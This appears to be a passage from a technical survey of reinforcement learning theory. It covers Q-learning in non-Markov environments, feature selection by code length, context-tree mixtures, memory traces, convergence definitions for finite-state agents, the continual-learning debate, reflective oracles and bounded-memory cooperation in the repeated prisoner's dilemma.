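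Only the aleatoric state is finite. The clock and the stored action values have no finite range. Dong and colleagues' resets do not stop the counts from growing, because the periods between resets keep doubling. After a million steps, each count may take about 20 bits.

Such a guarantee requires this growth. On the two-lever machine, every history has the same action values, so a single aleatoric state has zero distortion whichever lever is better. Always pulling the better lever has an averaging time of zero. The regret bound therefore implies that the average loss tends to zero in both cases, but by Cover and Hellman's bound, no agent whose entire memory is finite can achieve this.

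### Q-learning when the states are not Markov

Ordinary Q-learning has no bonus and keeps $\gamma$ fixed. The usual proof that it finds the optimal action values assumes that the states form an MDP. Majeed and Hutter proved in 2018 that this assumption can be weakened to require only that the optimal action values depend on the history only through the state. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, and its step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as $1/n$ does.

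The proof in Majeed's thesis treats each history as a separate update operator. For a history $h$ in state $s$, let

$$F_hq(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')\;\big|\;h,a\big].$$

If $Q^*(h,a)=q^*(s,a)$ for every history $h$ in state $s$, learning has a fixed target even though different histories in the same state can have different operators. The history equation then gives $F_hq^*(s,a)=q^*(s,a)$, and each operator shrinks the distance between any two tables of values to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. All the operators therefore move the estimates toward $q^*$, whatever order they come in.

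Majeed tested this on Hutter's four-observation process, with rewards adjusted for $\gamma=0.9$. The correct values of the two groups are about 4.74 and 5.26. Starting from 8 and 3, the estimates, averaged over 40 runs, converged to these values, although the groups do not form an MDP.

In a second test, the agent had to enter the right one of two keys. The environment accepted a right key with a probability equal to the share of keys it had accepted so far, but at least 1 percent. The state recorded whether the agent had just failed zero times, once, or at least twice in a row. The transition probabilities thus depended on the whole history, and Majeed chose rewards that exactly canceled their effect on the values:

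| Recent failures in a row | Right key | Value of right key | Value of wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 3 | −2.1 |
| 1 | x | 1 | −3 |
| 2 or more | y | 0 | −3 |

Majeed prints −2 for the wrong key in the first row, but the Bellman equation gives $\gamma-3$, which is −2.1 for $\gamma=0.9$. On average over 50 runs, Q-learning again learned the values.

Such exact cancellation is unlikely outside a constructed example. Majeed does not resolve the approximate case, and warns that Q-learning can diverge when it approximates values instead of storing each one. Dong and colleagues' theorem allows approximate agreement, but it bounds the lost reward and does not show that the estimates converge.

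Q-learning can also converge to wrong values. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) shows that Q-learning converges in environments that are not Markov but have stable long-run averages. In the game that rewards switching, suppose the agent has one state and explores by tossing a fair coin. Each action earns 1/2 on average, so at $\gamma=0.9$ both estimates converge to 5. The true values are 10 for switching and 9 for repeating.

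### Choosing the states from experience

All these results assume that the feature map is given. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) proposed that the agent choose its own map, using a criterion it can calculate from its history. Hutter described the method as a scaled-down, practical version of AIXI. A map might keep the latest observation, which is enough for chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, or the last two positions of a moving object, which give its velocity.

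The criterion is the length of a code for what the map leaves of the history:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi\mid h)=\mathrm{CL}(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+\mathrm{CL}(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions}).$$

Encoding $n$ symbols of $m$ kinds takes about $n$ times their entropy plus $\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2n$ bits. The second term is the number of bits used to encode the symbols' frequencies, which a sample of size $n$ determines only to a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$. The agent applies this formula separately to the symbols that follow each state-action pair.

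Suppose the rewards alternate between 0 and 1 for 1,000 steps, each observation is an irrelevant coin toss, and there is only one action. Three maps then have these approximate costs in bits:

| What the state records | Code for states | Code for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Latest reward | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Latest reward and latest coin toss | 1,048 | 16 | 1,064 |

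The rewards take more bits to encode if the map stores too little, and the states take more bits if it stores irrelevant noise. If the criterion counted only the bits for the rewards, the third map would score almost as well as the second.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) uses an extended version of this cost, then applies value iteration or Q-learning to the MDP that the chosen map induces. The final map may need few states, but the agent must keep its history during the search to evaluate new maps, because counts collected under one map do not generally determine the counts under another.

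### A mixture over context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes another scaled-down version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, rather than choosing a single map. It also replaces the exhaustive search over future actions with random sampling of promising ones.

A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. It looks further back only where a branch requires it. For example, a tree might use one bit if the latest bit is 0 and three bits if it is 1. There are 26 trees with a maximum depth of 3 and 458,330 with a maximum depth of 5. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, averages over all of them without listing them. At each node above the maximum depth it computes

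$$P=\tfrac12P_{\text{stop}}+\tfrac12P_0P_1,$$

where $P_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of the data at that node if the tree ends there, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities from its two branches. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so with depth $D$ the agent updates $D+1$ nodes.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby parts of the maze. They did not give it the rules. The agent came close to the best possible reward on most of the small problems. In Pac-Man it learned useful behavior but still played far from optimally.

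The depth limit restricts the mixture to environments that can be predicted from the last $D$ bits. If a lamp flashes more than $D$ bits before a bell rings, no tree in the mixture can use the flash to predict the bell. The counts at the nodes still grow without limit, so MC-AIXI-CTW, like Dong and colleagues' agent, keeps a finite description of the situation and unbounded records of what followed it.

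### Memory traces

The running averages that Eberhard and colleagues studied keep a faint record of old observations without a fixed cutoff. Each observation $y_t$ is a vector with a 1 in the position for that observation and 0 elsewhere. The memory trace is

$$z_t=\lambda z_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)y_t,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old observations fade.

With unlimited precision, a trace can preserve the whole observation history. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, any two different finite histories of observations have different traces. This can fail when $\lambda$ is irrational. For example, if $\lambda+\lambda^2=1$, so that $\lambda\approx0.618$, observing B twice and then A leaves the same trace as observing A twice and then B.

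The advantage over windows is therefore in learning. The theorems concern estimating the value of a fixed policy from recorded runs. To limit what the agent must learn, Eberhard and colleagues consider only functions whose values at two traces differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. They measure the size of each class of functions by the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. A smaller class gives a better guarantee for the same amount of data.

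For $\lambda<1/2$, traces and windows are equivalent by this measure, up to constant factors. For larger $\lambda$, traces can be far more efficient. In a T-maze with a corridor of length $k$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ possible observations, predicting as well as possible requires a class whose size grows like $|\mathcal Y|^k$ with a window, but at most like $k^{|\mathcal Y|-1}$ with a trace that uses $\lambda=(k-1)/k$. These sizes enter an upper bound on the error, so the theorem leaves open whether some other method could learn efficiently from windows.

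Eberhard and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent moved at random among 1,001 positions and observed which of 11 sections it was in, but half of the observations were random. Estimates based on a trace needed 11 parameters, while those based on a window of $m$ observations needed $11^m$, and the traces gave clearly smaller errors. In the second, a neural network learned to act in the T-maze. When the task required a long memory, a trace combined with the current observation outperformed a window as long as the corridor.

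A finite-state agent has to round the numbers in its trace, but this may do no harm. In a T-maze with $k=100$, the first signal still has a weight of about 0.0037 in the trace at the end. If the agent rounds each number to 15 binary places at every step, the accumulated error stays below 0.0016, so the agent can still tell which signal it saw.

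## What it means for a finite agent to stop learning

In an MDP, an agent has converged when its behavior in each environment state stops changing. Because states recur, an observer can check this by comparing the agent's choices on different visits to the same state.

This comparison is impossible if the environment depends on the whole history, because no history recurs. If we instead required the agent to act identically after all sufficiently long histories, an agent that alternates between two levers forever would fail the test, although its routine never changes. If we looked at the policy as a whole, no agent would ever change, because a policy is a fixed function from histories to action probabilities.

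A finite-state agent is a fixed machine, because learning only moves it from one state to another. For example, a Q-learning program with a fixed amount of memory is the same machine before and after training.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines learning relative to a chosen set of simpler agents, called a basis. For example, the basis may contain one agent for each setting of a neural network's weights. A learning agent switches between members of the basis, and it stops learning if it eventually acts like one member forever. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

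In an example from Abel and colleagues, the environment switches at random among ten MDPs, on average once every 1,000 steps. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 received more reward than a version whose step size shrank to zero. But whether an agent counts as having stopped learning depends on the choice of basis. An agent that belongs to the basis counts as having stopped from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that a change of basis can almost always turn a continual problem into one that is not continual, but they argue that limits on memory and computation usually suggest a natural basis.

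### Convergence in behavior

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* needs no basis, because Abel and colleagues count states there instead. Let $\lambda(h)$ be the action probabilities of agent $\lambda$ after history $h$. Its minimal size after $t$ steps in environment $\nu$ is

$$c_t(\lambda,\nu)=\min\{n:\ \forall h\ \exists\lambda_n\ \forall h'\ \ \lambda_n(hh')=\lambda(hh')\}.$$

Here $h$ is any possible history of at least $t$ steps, $\lambda_n$ is an agent with $n$ states, and $h'$ is any possible continuation of $h$. Behavior has converged when $c_t$ can no longer fall.

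Consider an agent that pulls the left lever once and the right lever once, then settles. If the right lever paid 1, it pulls right forever; otherwise it pulls left forever. It has four states: "test left", "test right", "keep left" and "keep right". Its minimal size depends on the environment:

| Steps taken | Right pays 1, left pays 0 | Right pays 0, left pays 1 | Each pull pays 1 with probability 1/2 |
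|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first environment, the right lever never pays 0, so one state can replace "test right" and "keep right". In the third environment, the agent may settle on either lever, but one state is still enough after two steps because the definition allows a different $\lambda_n$ for each history.

Abel and colleagues prove that $c_t$ never rises, lies between 1 and the agent's actual number of states, and has a limit. Since $c_t$ is a whole number, it reaches this limit after finitely many steps. Every finite-state agent therefore converges in behavior in every environment, so the definition distinguishes agents only by when they converge and how many states they still need. An agent that settles on one action has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a policy based on the current state needs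 at most one state per environment state.

The paper's example is an agent that alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one of them forever. The paper gives the agent's initial minimal size as two states, but this is correct only if its observations change permanently after the tenth step. Without that change, the agent has to count the steps, which takes ten or eleven states, depending on which action it ends up repeating.

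### Convergence in performance

The second definition compares the agent's prospects each time it returns to the same agent state. Let $v(h)$ be its performance after $h$, which can be any bounded measure of future reward, such as the discounted value. The distortion after $t$ steps is

$$\delta_t(\lambda,\nu)=\sup_{h,h'}|v(h)-v(hh')|,$$

where $h$ has at least $t$ steps, $h'$ has at least one, and the agent is in the same state after $h$ and after $hh'$. If the distortion is zero, performance changes only when the agent's state changes. Abel and colleagues prove that $\delta_t$ never rises and has a limit. Unlike the distortion in Dong and colleagues' regret bound, it concerns the agent's own performance rather than the optimal action values.

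The agent that tests two levers has zero distortion from the start in all three environments, because it visits each testing state only once and its prospects never change after it settles. Its performance therefore converges before its behavior does.

The minimal size can also converge before the distortion does. Suppose a one-state agent always pulls the same lever, which gives a reward of 0 for ten steps and 1 on every step after that, and performance is the next reward. The minimal size is 1 throughout, but the distortion is 1 until ten steps have passed and 0 from then on. Neither kind of convergence therefore implies that the other has already happened.

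The distortion may also stay positive forever. In the guessing game with the binary counting sequence, an agent that always guesses 0 has a minimal size of 1, but its next reward keeps changing between 0 and 1. Abel and colleagues suspect that in some environments the distortion never reaches its limit. One example is a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. If performance is the expected next reward, a one-state agent has a distortion of $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ steps, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

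Abel and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the limiting distortion is zero whenever an agent in an MDP settles on a policy based on the current state. In an MDP that alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, a one-state agent has a fixed policy, but with $\gamma=0.9$ its value alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. Their proof overlooks that the agent can be in the same state at two times when the environment is in different states.

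Another proposition avoids the problem by requiring the agent's state to record the latest observation. The distortion in an MDP is then zero from the first step. It stays zero even while the agent is improving, because each improvement moves the agent to a different agent state. Zero distortion therefore does not show that learning has ended.

The results discussed here leave open whether a finite-state version of Q-learning can converge in MDPs in the usual sense. The standard proof, at least, does not apply, because it requires step sizes that shrink toward zero without ever reaching it, and a finite-state agent has only finitely many step sizes.

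### The case against Markov decision processes

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the MDP is the wrong model for agents that should keep learning. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. In continual learning, learning should never end.
2. A fixed optimal policy would end it, so the environments of interest should not have one.
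3. MDPs, with the assumptions that usually accompany them, do have one.
4. Those assumptions also let the agent restart or return to earlier states, which is impossible in the real world. Without such returns, nobody can estimate an expected total reward by repeated trials.

They add that most benchmark tasks consist of episodes that start afresh, which further encourages researchers to look for a fixed policy. They would not consider adding hidden states enough, because POMDPs usually come with similar assumptions.

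One proposal is to replace MDPs with history processes, which are the environments of the general theory with no further assumptions. With discounted rewards, every such environment still has an optimal policy, which is a fixed function of the history. But there may be no optimal policy among those the agent can represent, so the second premise depends on the agent's limits as well as on the environment.

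In place of optimality, they propose hindsight rationality, an idea from game theory. The agent sorts histories into finitely many states, and after each history a learning rule $\sigma$ selects a policy for those states. A deviation $\varphi$ systematically replaces the selected policy with another. After $n$ steps, the agent's regret for not having deviated is

$$\rho_n(\varphi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\varphi(\sigma),h_t\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\Big|\,\sigma,h_t\Big]\Big),$$

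where $h_t$ is the history at time $t$ and the horizon $H$ is long enough that later rewards hardly count. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret tends to zero for each of them in every environment. The simplest deviations always substitute the same policy.

Each comparison starts from a situation the agent actually reached. An agent that chooses its actions randomly enough can therefore estimate the regret from its own experience, by giving more weight to actions the deviation would have made more likely. But like asymptotic optimality, deviation regret does not account for how the agent got into its situation, so an agent stuck in a trap can do as well as one that avoided it. Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret does not rank agents, and recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well to the situations it meets.

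Their learning rule may use the whole history, and it needs to, because Meron and Feder showed that every finite-state agent keeps a positive regret on some sequence in the guessing game. This holds even if the only deviations are always guessing 0 and always guessing 1.

### The case for keeping them

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) defends the assumption of ergodicity, which roughly means that long-run averages do not depend on where the agent starts. The paper proves that continual learning neither requires this assumption nor rules it out. In its ergodic example, the environment has one state and two actions. The first action is best for $n$ steps, the second is best for the next $m$ steps, and the pattern repeats forever. The best agent must keep switching, so it never stops learning relative to a basis of fixed choices.

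The same example weakens the second premise of Bowling and Elelimy's argument. If the state also records the position in the cycle, the environment is an ordinary MDP with $n+m$ states and a fixed optimal policy, which an agent with $n+m$ states can follow exactly. Whether this agent learns forever or follows a fixed routine depends on what we count as a state.

MDPs also provide a common standard, since one can rank agents by their average reward in the same environment. Bowling and Elelimy accept that empirical comparisons may still need expected reward. Their objection to assuming that agents can undo mistakes is stronger, because some environments contain traps from which an agent cannot recover.

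### A world that contains the agent

Bowling and Elelimy appeal to Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis, according to which the world is too complex for an agent to represent fully, however much capacity the agent has. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make this precise by placing the agent inside its environment.

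The environment is a computation on infinitely many cells that all follow the same local rule, and it can simulate any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of an infinite grid is black or white and its next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. The agent occupies finitely many cells, some of which hold its inputs, outputs and internal state. If the outside world affects its internal state only through the inputs, the agent is a finite-state agent in a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states, however many cells it occupies.

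They measure continual adaptation by interactivity. Let $b$ stand for the agent's inputs and outputs, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. The interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

Interactivity is high if future behavior is complex on its own but easy to produce from a record of past behavior. Constant behavior scores near zero because it is simple. Coin tossing also scores near zero, because the past does not help predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity grows in proportion to the agent's capacity, up to constant factors.

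They call the link between interactivity and adaptation a thesis and acknowledge that it is speculative. One difficulty is that a machine can have high interactivity without learning anything. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays back a stored random string of 1,000 bits while its inputs stay constant. Once it has completed a cycle, its interactivity over the next 1,000 steps is close to 1,000 bits. But its minimal size never changes, so by Abel and colleagues' definition its behavior has converged from the start.

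Because $K$ is not computable, the experiments replace program length with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behavior, and its score over a planned stretch of behavior is

$$\sum_k\big[(\text{error of the frozen predictor})_k^2-(\text{error of the updated predictor})_k^2\big].$$

The policy therefore favors behavior that the predictor cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal is suboptimal if it stops learning. This is unsurprising because the goal itself rewards endless learning. Once the predictor stops changing, the two errors are equal and the score is zero.

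The experiments had no outside environment. The agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned ten steps ahead. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a network of up to four layers. A purely linear network sustained its interactivity and produced slowly changing waves. A network with ReLU units, which are a common nonlinear type, failed to sustain its interactivity, and its actions showed no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score substantially, but widening them helped only slightly.

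Lewandowski and colleagues caution that unstable training may explain part of the difference. Training had to trace the effect of each change to the policy through ten planned steps of four layers each, or 40 layers in all. The results therefore concern how well particular networks can pursue this goal and do not test whether a memory limit makes endless learning necessary.

### Does a memory limit make learning endless?

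A memory limit alone does not mean that an agent must keep learning to do as well as possible, even in a world that exceeds every finite agent's capacity. In the guessing game with the binary counting sequence, an agent that always guesses 0 never learns, yet in the long run it does as well as any other finite-state agent.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, reach a similar conclusion using information theory. They call an environment non-stationary for an agent if new observations always contain information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. An environment can be non-stationary for an agent with limited memory even if an agent with unlimited memory would eventually have nothing left to learn. But they note that the best agent with limited memory may converge if all parts of the history are equally informative.

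For example, suppose coin tosses fix the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and at each step the agent sees a random question and its answer. An agent with ten bits of memory can store the answers to questions 1 to 10 and ignore the rest. It then stops changing once each of those ten questions has come up. It keeps seeing answers it does not know, but storing one would mean discarding another that is just as useful. Ten bits of memory can remove at most ten bits of uncertainty about the 1,000 answers, so no agent with that much memory does better in the long run by Kumar and colleagues' measure of prediction error.

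Kumar and colleagues therefore treat endless learning as a separate requirement for a good test environment. They also require that extra capacity always bring a substantial improvement: the lowest error that an agent with capacity $c$ can reach must shrink like $1/c^k$ for some fixed $k>0$. If $k=1$, ten times the capacity cuts that error to a tenth. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise adds an assumption to its limit on computation, since it describes forgetting old knowledge as useful when the environment is "changing".

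An agent has to keep updating because the information it stores loses its value. This can happen even if the rules of the environment never change. Rojas and Lee describe an agent that explores a large, unchanging environment with a model too simple to fit all of it at once, so the agent has to adjust the model in each new region.

In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) analyze an agent that tracks a constantly changing hidden state through noisy readings and can retain at most $B$ bits of information about the past on average. If the hidden state is a single number, the memory limit adds an amount proportional to $4^{-B}$ to the expected squared error, so each extra bit cuts this added error to a quarter. The agent must keep updating its estimate, but in the long run it can use the same update rule at every step, so it can be described either as learning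 forever or as operating as a fixed machine.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that an agent should keep learning after deployment if it cannot reach optimal behavior and still receives a reward signal. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop, because it already plays optimally. The paper's main examples of success are Cursor's code-completion system, which collects new data and updates its model every 1.5 to 2 hours, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor's system showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft's system earned more than \$30 million in additional revenue per year. These figures support learning from real users, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from never stopping.

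## Predicting and playing against other agents

An environment can also keep changing because it contains other agents that learn. Each agent then needs hypotheses about the others, whose behavior depends partly on what they have learned about that agent. One class of policies includes the Bayesian learners that draw their hypotheses from it, but using this class takes unlimited memory and an uncomputable device. Finite-state policies do not form such a class. In some games, however, a memory limit can make cooperation stable between players who would otherwise betray each other.

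### The grain of truth

For any one agent, the game and the other agents' policies together form an ordinary environment. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and the second gets it if they differ. If the second agent always shows heads, for example, the first is in an environment where showing heads always earns a reward of 1.

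An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would earn the agent more against the other agents' policies, and an ε-best response if no other policy would earn it more than ε extra. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

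A Bayesian agent predicts the others with a mixture over a class of policies. Its beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight to the policies the others follow. When all the agents are Bayesian, the class must therefore include the policies that are optimal for mixtures over the class itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use a slightly weaker condition, that the mixture must not rule out anything that can happen.

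Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea of a grain of truth in 1993 for games that repeat the same round forever. Each player knows its own rewards, sees the others' actions and acts optimally given its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give the others' true policies positive probability, the players eventually behave almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any ε > 0. This happens because the players' predictions become accurate, and a best response to accurate predictions is nearly a best response to the others' true policies. The players need not know each other's rewards or assume that the others are rational.

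A small class with this property exists for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player's reward is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/4 |

Each policy in the class cooperates either forever or until a fixed round, when it starts defecting for good. If the other player defects earlier, the policy defects from the next round on. After any defection, the best response is to keep defecting, so a Bayesian player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and any choice it makes gives a policy in the class.

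Leike notes that the class no longer has this property if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose a player assigns probability 0.9 to its opponent defecting from round 5 on and probability 0.1 to its opponent playing tit-for-tat. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in round 5. If the opponent cooperated in round 5, it must be playing tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates again in round 6. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because tit-for-tat never defects first and the others never cooperate again after defecting.

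John Nachbar's objection is that richer classes run into a general obstacle. For repeated games like matching pennies, he proved that no class of policies can meet all of these conditions:

- The agents learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping its actions.
- For every randomizing policy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
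- Every agent has an ε-best response in the class.

The conflict is easy to see if all policies are deterministic. Suppose the first agent follows $\pi$ in matching pennies. The second agent can swap $\pi$'s actions so that it always shows the opposite side. The first agent then loses every round, although it would win every round if it had learned to predict its opponent. Universal predictors fall outside the class they predict for the same reason.

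### Why finite-state policies leave out their own learners

A Bayesian agent may need infinitely many states even if it expects to meet only finite-state opponents. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 2/3 in every round or with probability 1/3 in every round, and both are equally likely at first. Each of these opponents needs only one state. The Bayesian agent's best response is to show whichever side the opponent has shown more often. No finite-state policy can do this, because it requires the same unlimited count as the two-lever machine.

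The problem remains if the opponents are deterministic. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives positive weight to every deterministic finite-state policy and considers only its next reward. It loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ rounds to an opponent with initial weight $w$, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's predictor.

If the Bayesian agent had only $m$ states, some opponent with $m$ states would beat it in every round, as in the construction for finite-state predictors. The Bayesian agent therefore needs infinitely many states.

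Limiting the opponents to $m$ states makes the class of opponents finite, so a finite-state agent can learn which one it faces. But by the same argument, that agent needs more than $m$ states. Two agents of this kind cannot both have a grain of truth about each other, because each would need more states than the other.

### Reflective oracles

Programs with unlimited memory face a similar problem. If two programs predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes. Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed the reflective oracle to avoid this, and Kim and Lee also used it for AIQI.

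A question to the oracle consists of a randomizing program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$. The oracle answers yes if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and no if $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$. Otherwise it may answer at random. Random answers prevent a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about itself. For example, a program could query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

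Programs that may run forever no longer produce defective environments either, because the oracle consistently assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that the class of all environments computable with such an oracle contains other Bayesian agents over the same class.

The main step is to compute a best action. For two actions $a$ and $b$, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

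$$\tfrac12\big[Q^*_\xi(h,a)-Q^*_\xi(h,b)+1\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If $a$ is better, the answer is yes; if $b$ is better, it is no. In a tie either action is optimal, and the oracle's random answer chooses between them. Agents in matching pennies can randomize in this way even though each is only trying to maximize its reward.

Nachbar's theorem does not rule out this class because the class violates the third condition. Given a fixed list of all programs, one policy in the class queries the oracle at step $t$ about program number $t$ and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action to which the policy that queries the oracle in this way gives probability zero.

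Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. If a small random number from a continuous range changes each reward, two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other. Leike replies that the class is countable, so it excludes such arbitrary real numbers. Avoiding the obstacle therefore depends on exact ties between actions, which the oracle can arrange.

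The agents are not computable, because they rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can replace. Leike and colleagues did construct a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. The agents also need their whole history, and they must all use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. Wyeth and colleagues also note that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a solution for known repeated games.

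If the agents do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to play near-best responses. In Leike's example, one agent repeats heads, heads, tails in matching pennies while the other always shows heads, and they average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3. Each could win every round by responding to the other's routine, but neither tries anything else because each has a dogmatic prior in favor of its own. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1 in any computable game. They may still end up defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

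### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the reflective oracle but changes what the agent predicts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the mixture assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The prior favors universes with similar agents, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones.

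This can change the best action in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent believes that, whether it cooperates or defects, the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$. It expects a payoff of $\frac34p$ from cooperating and $\frac14p+(1-p)=1-\frac34p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ exceeds 2/3. Against an exact copy, $p$ is 1, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always gains 1/4 by defecting.

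The paper proves that these agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its beliefs about the universe and itself, but which need not be a Nash equilibrium. The agents can cooperate in cases where Kalai and Lehrer's players would refuse, but they need no less memory or computation.

### Cooperation between players who cannot count

Ordinary players can also cooperate if they have too little memory to exploit each other. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly $N$ rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If their memory is unlimited, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a last round in which a player might cooperate, and that player could gain 1/4 by defecting there instead. It would lose nothing later, since both players defect in every later round.

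Now let each player choose a deterministic machine with a limited number of states. One machine with two states cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If both players choose it, they cooperate throughout. A player can gain only by defecting in round $N$ and no earlier. For $N=10$, the total rewards are:

| First defection | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7.50 |
| Round 10 | 7.75 |
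| Round 9 | 7.25 |
| Round 8 | 6.75 |

A machine needs $N$ states to defect only in the last round of an $N$-round game. Until that round both players cooperate, so the machine's current state alone determines its next one. A machine with fewer than $N$ states must repeat a state within $N$ rounds and enter a cycle. Its state in round $N$ then also occurs in an earlier round, so it would defect in that round too. If each player may use at least two states but at most $N-1$, neither can gain by changing machines, so cooperation in every round is an equilibrium.

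The argument depends on deterministic updates. For example, when $N=10$, a machine can have eight cooperating states in a row followed by one defecting state. After each round of cooperation, it advances with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays in the same state. It first defects in round 9 with probability 0.10 and in round 10 with probability 0.20, so it gains 0.025 on average with only nine states.

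Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number $k$ and a long enough game of $N$ rounds, if both size limits lie between $N^{1/k}$ and $N^k$, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and each averages at least $\frac34-\frac1{4k}$ per round. Roughly speaking, the players must remember and repeat complicated sequences of actions, which uses up the states they would need to count.

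Some upper limit on the number of states is necessary. In a game of $N$ rounds, a machine with $2^N-1$ states can store every sequence of the other player's actions that it may have to respond to, so it can follow any deterministic policy. If both players have that many states, the memory limit has no effect and they always defect. For ten rounds, this takes 1,023 states, or ten bits of memory.

Neyman (1995), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, measures the complexity of a policy by the number of states in the smallest machine that can execute it. A later version of the paper extends the result to other two-player games. It considers games of at least $n$ rounds in which both players' limits on the number of states are at least $n$ and one of these limits grows more slowly than exponentially. As $n$ grows, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all average payoffs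 that the game allows and that give each player at least as much as the other could hold it to in a single round.

Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) reached a less favorable conclusion about an endless game: permanent cooperation cannot be the outcome. This result holds when machines may have any finite number of states, each player prefers the smaller of two machines with the same average reward, and each player's machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game.

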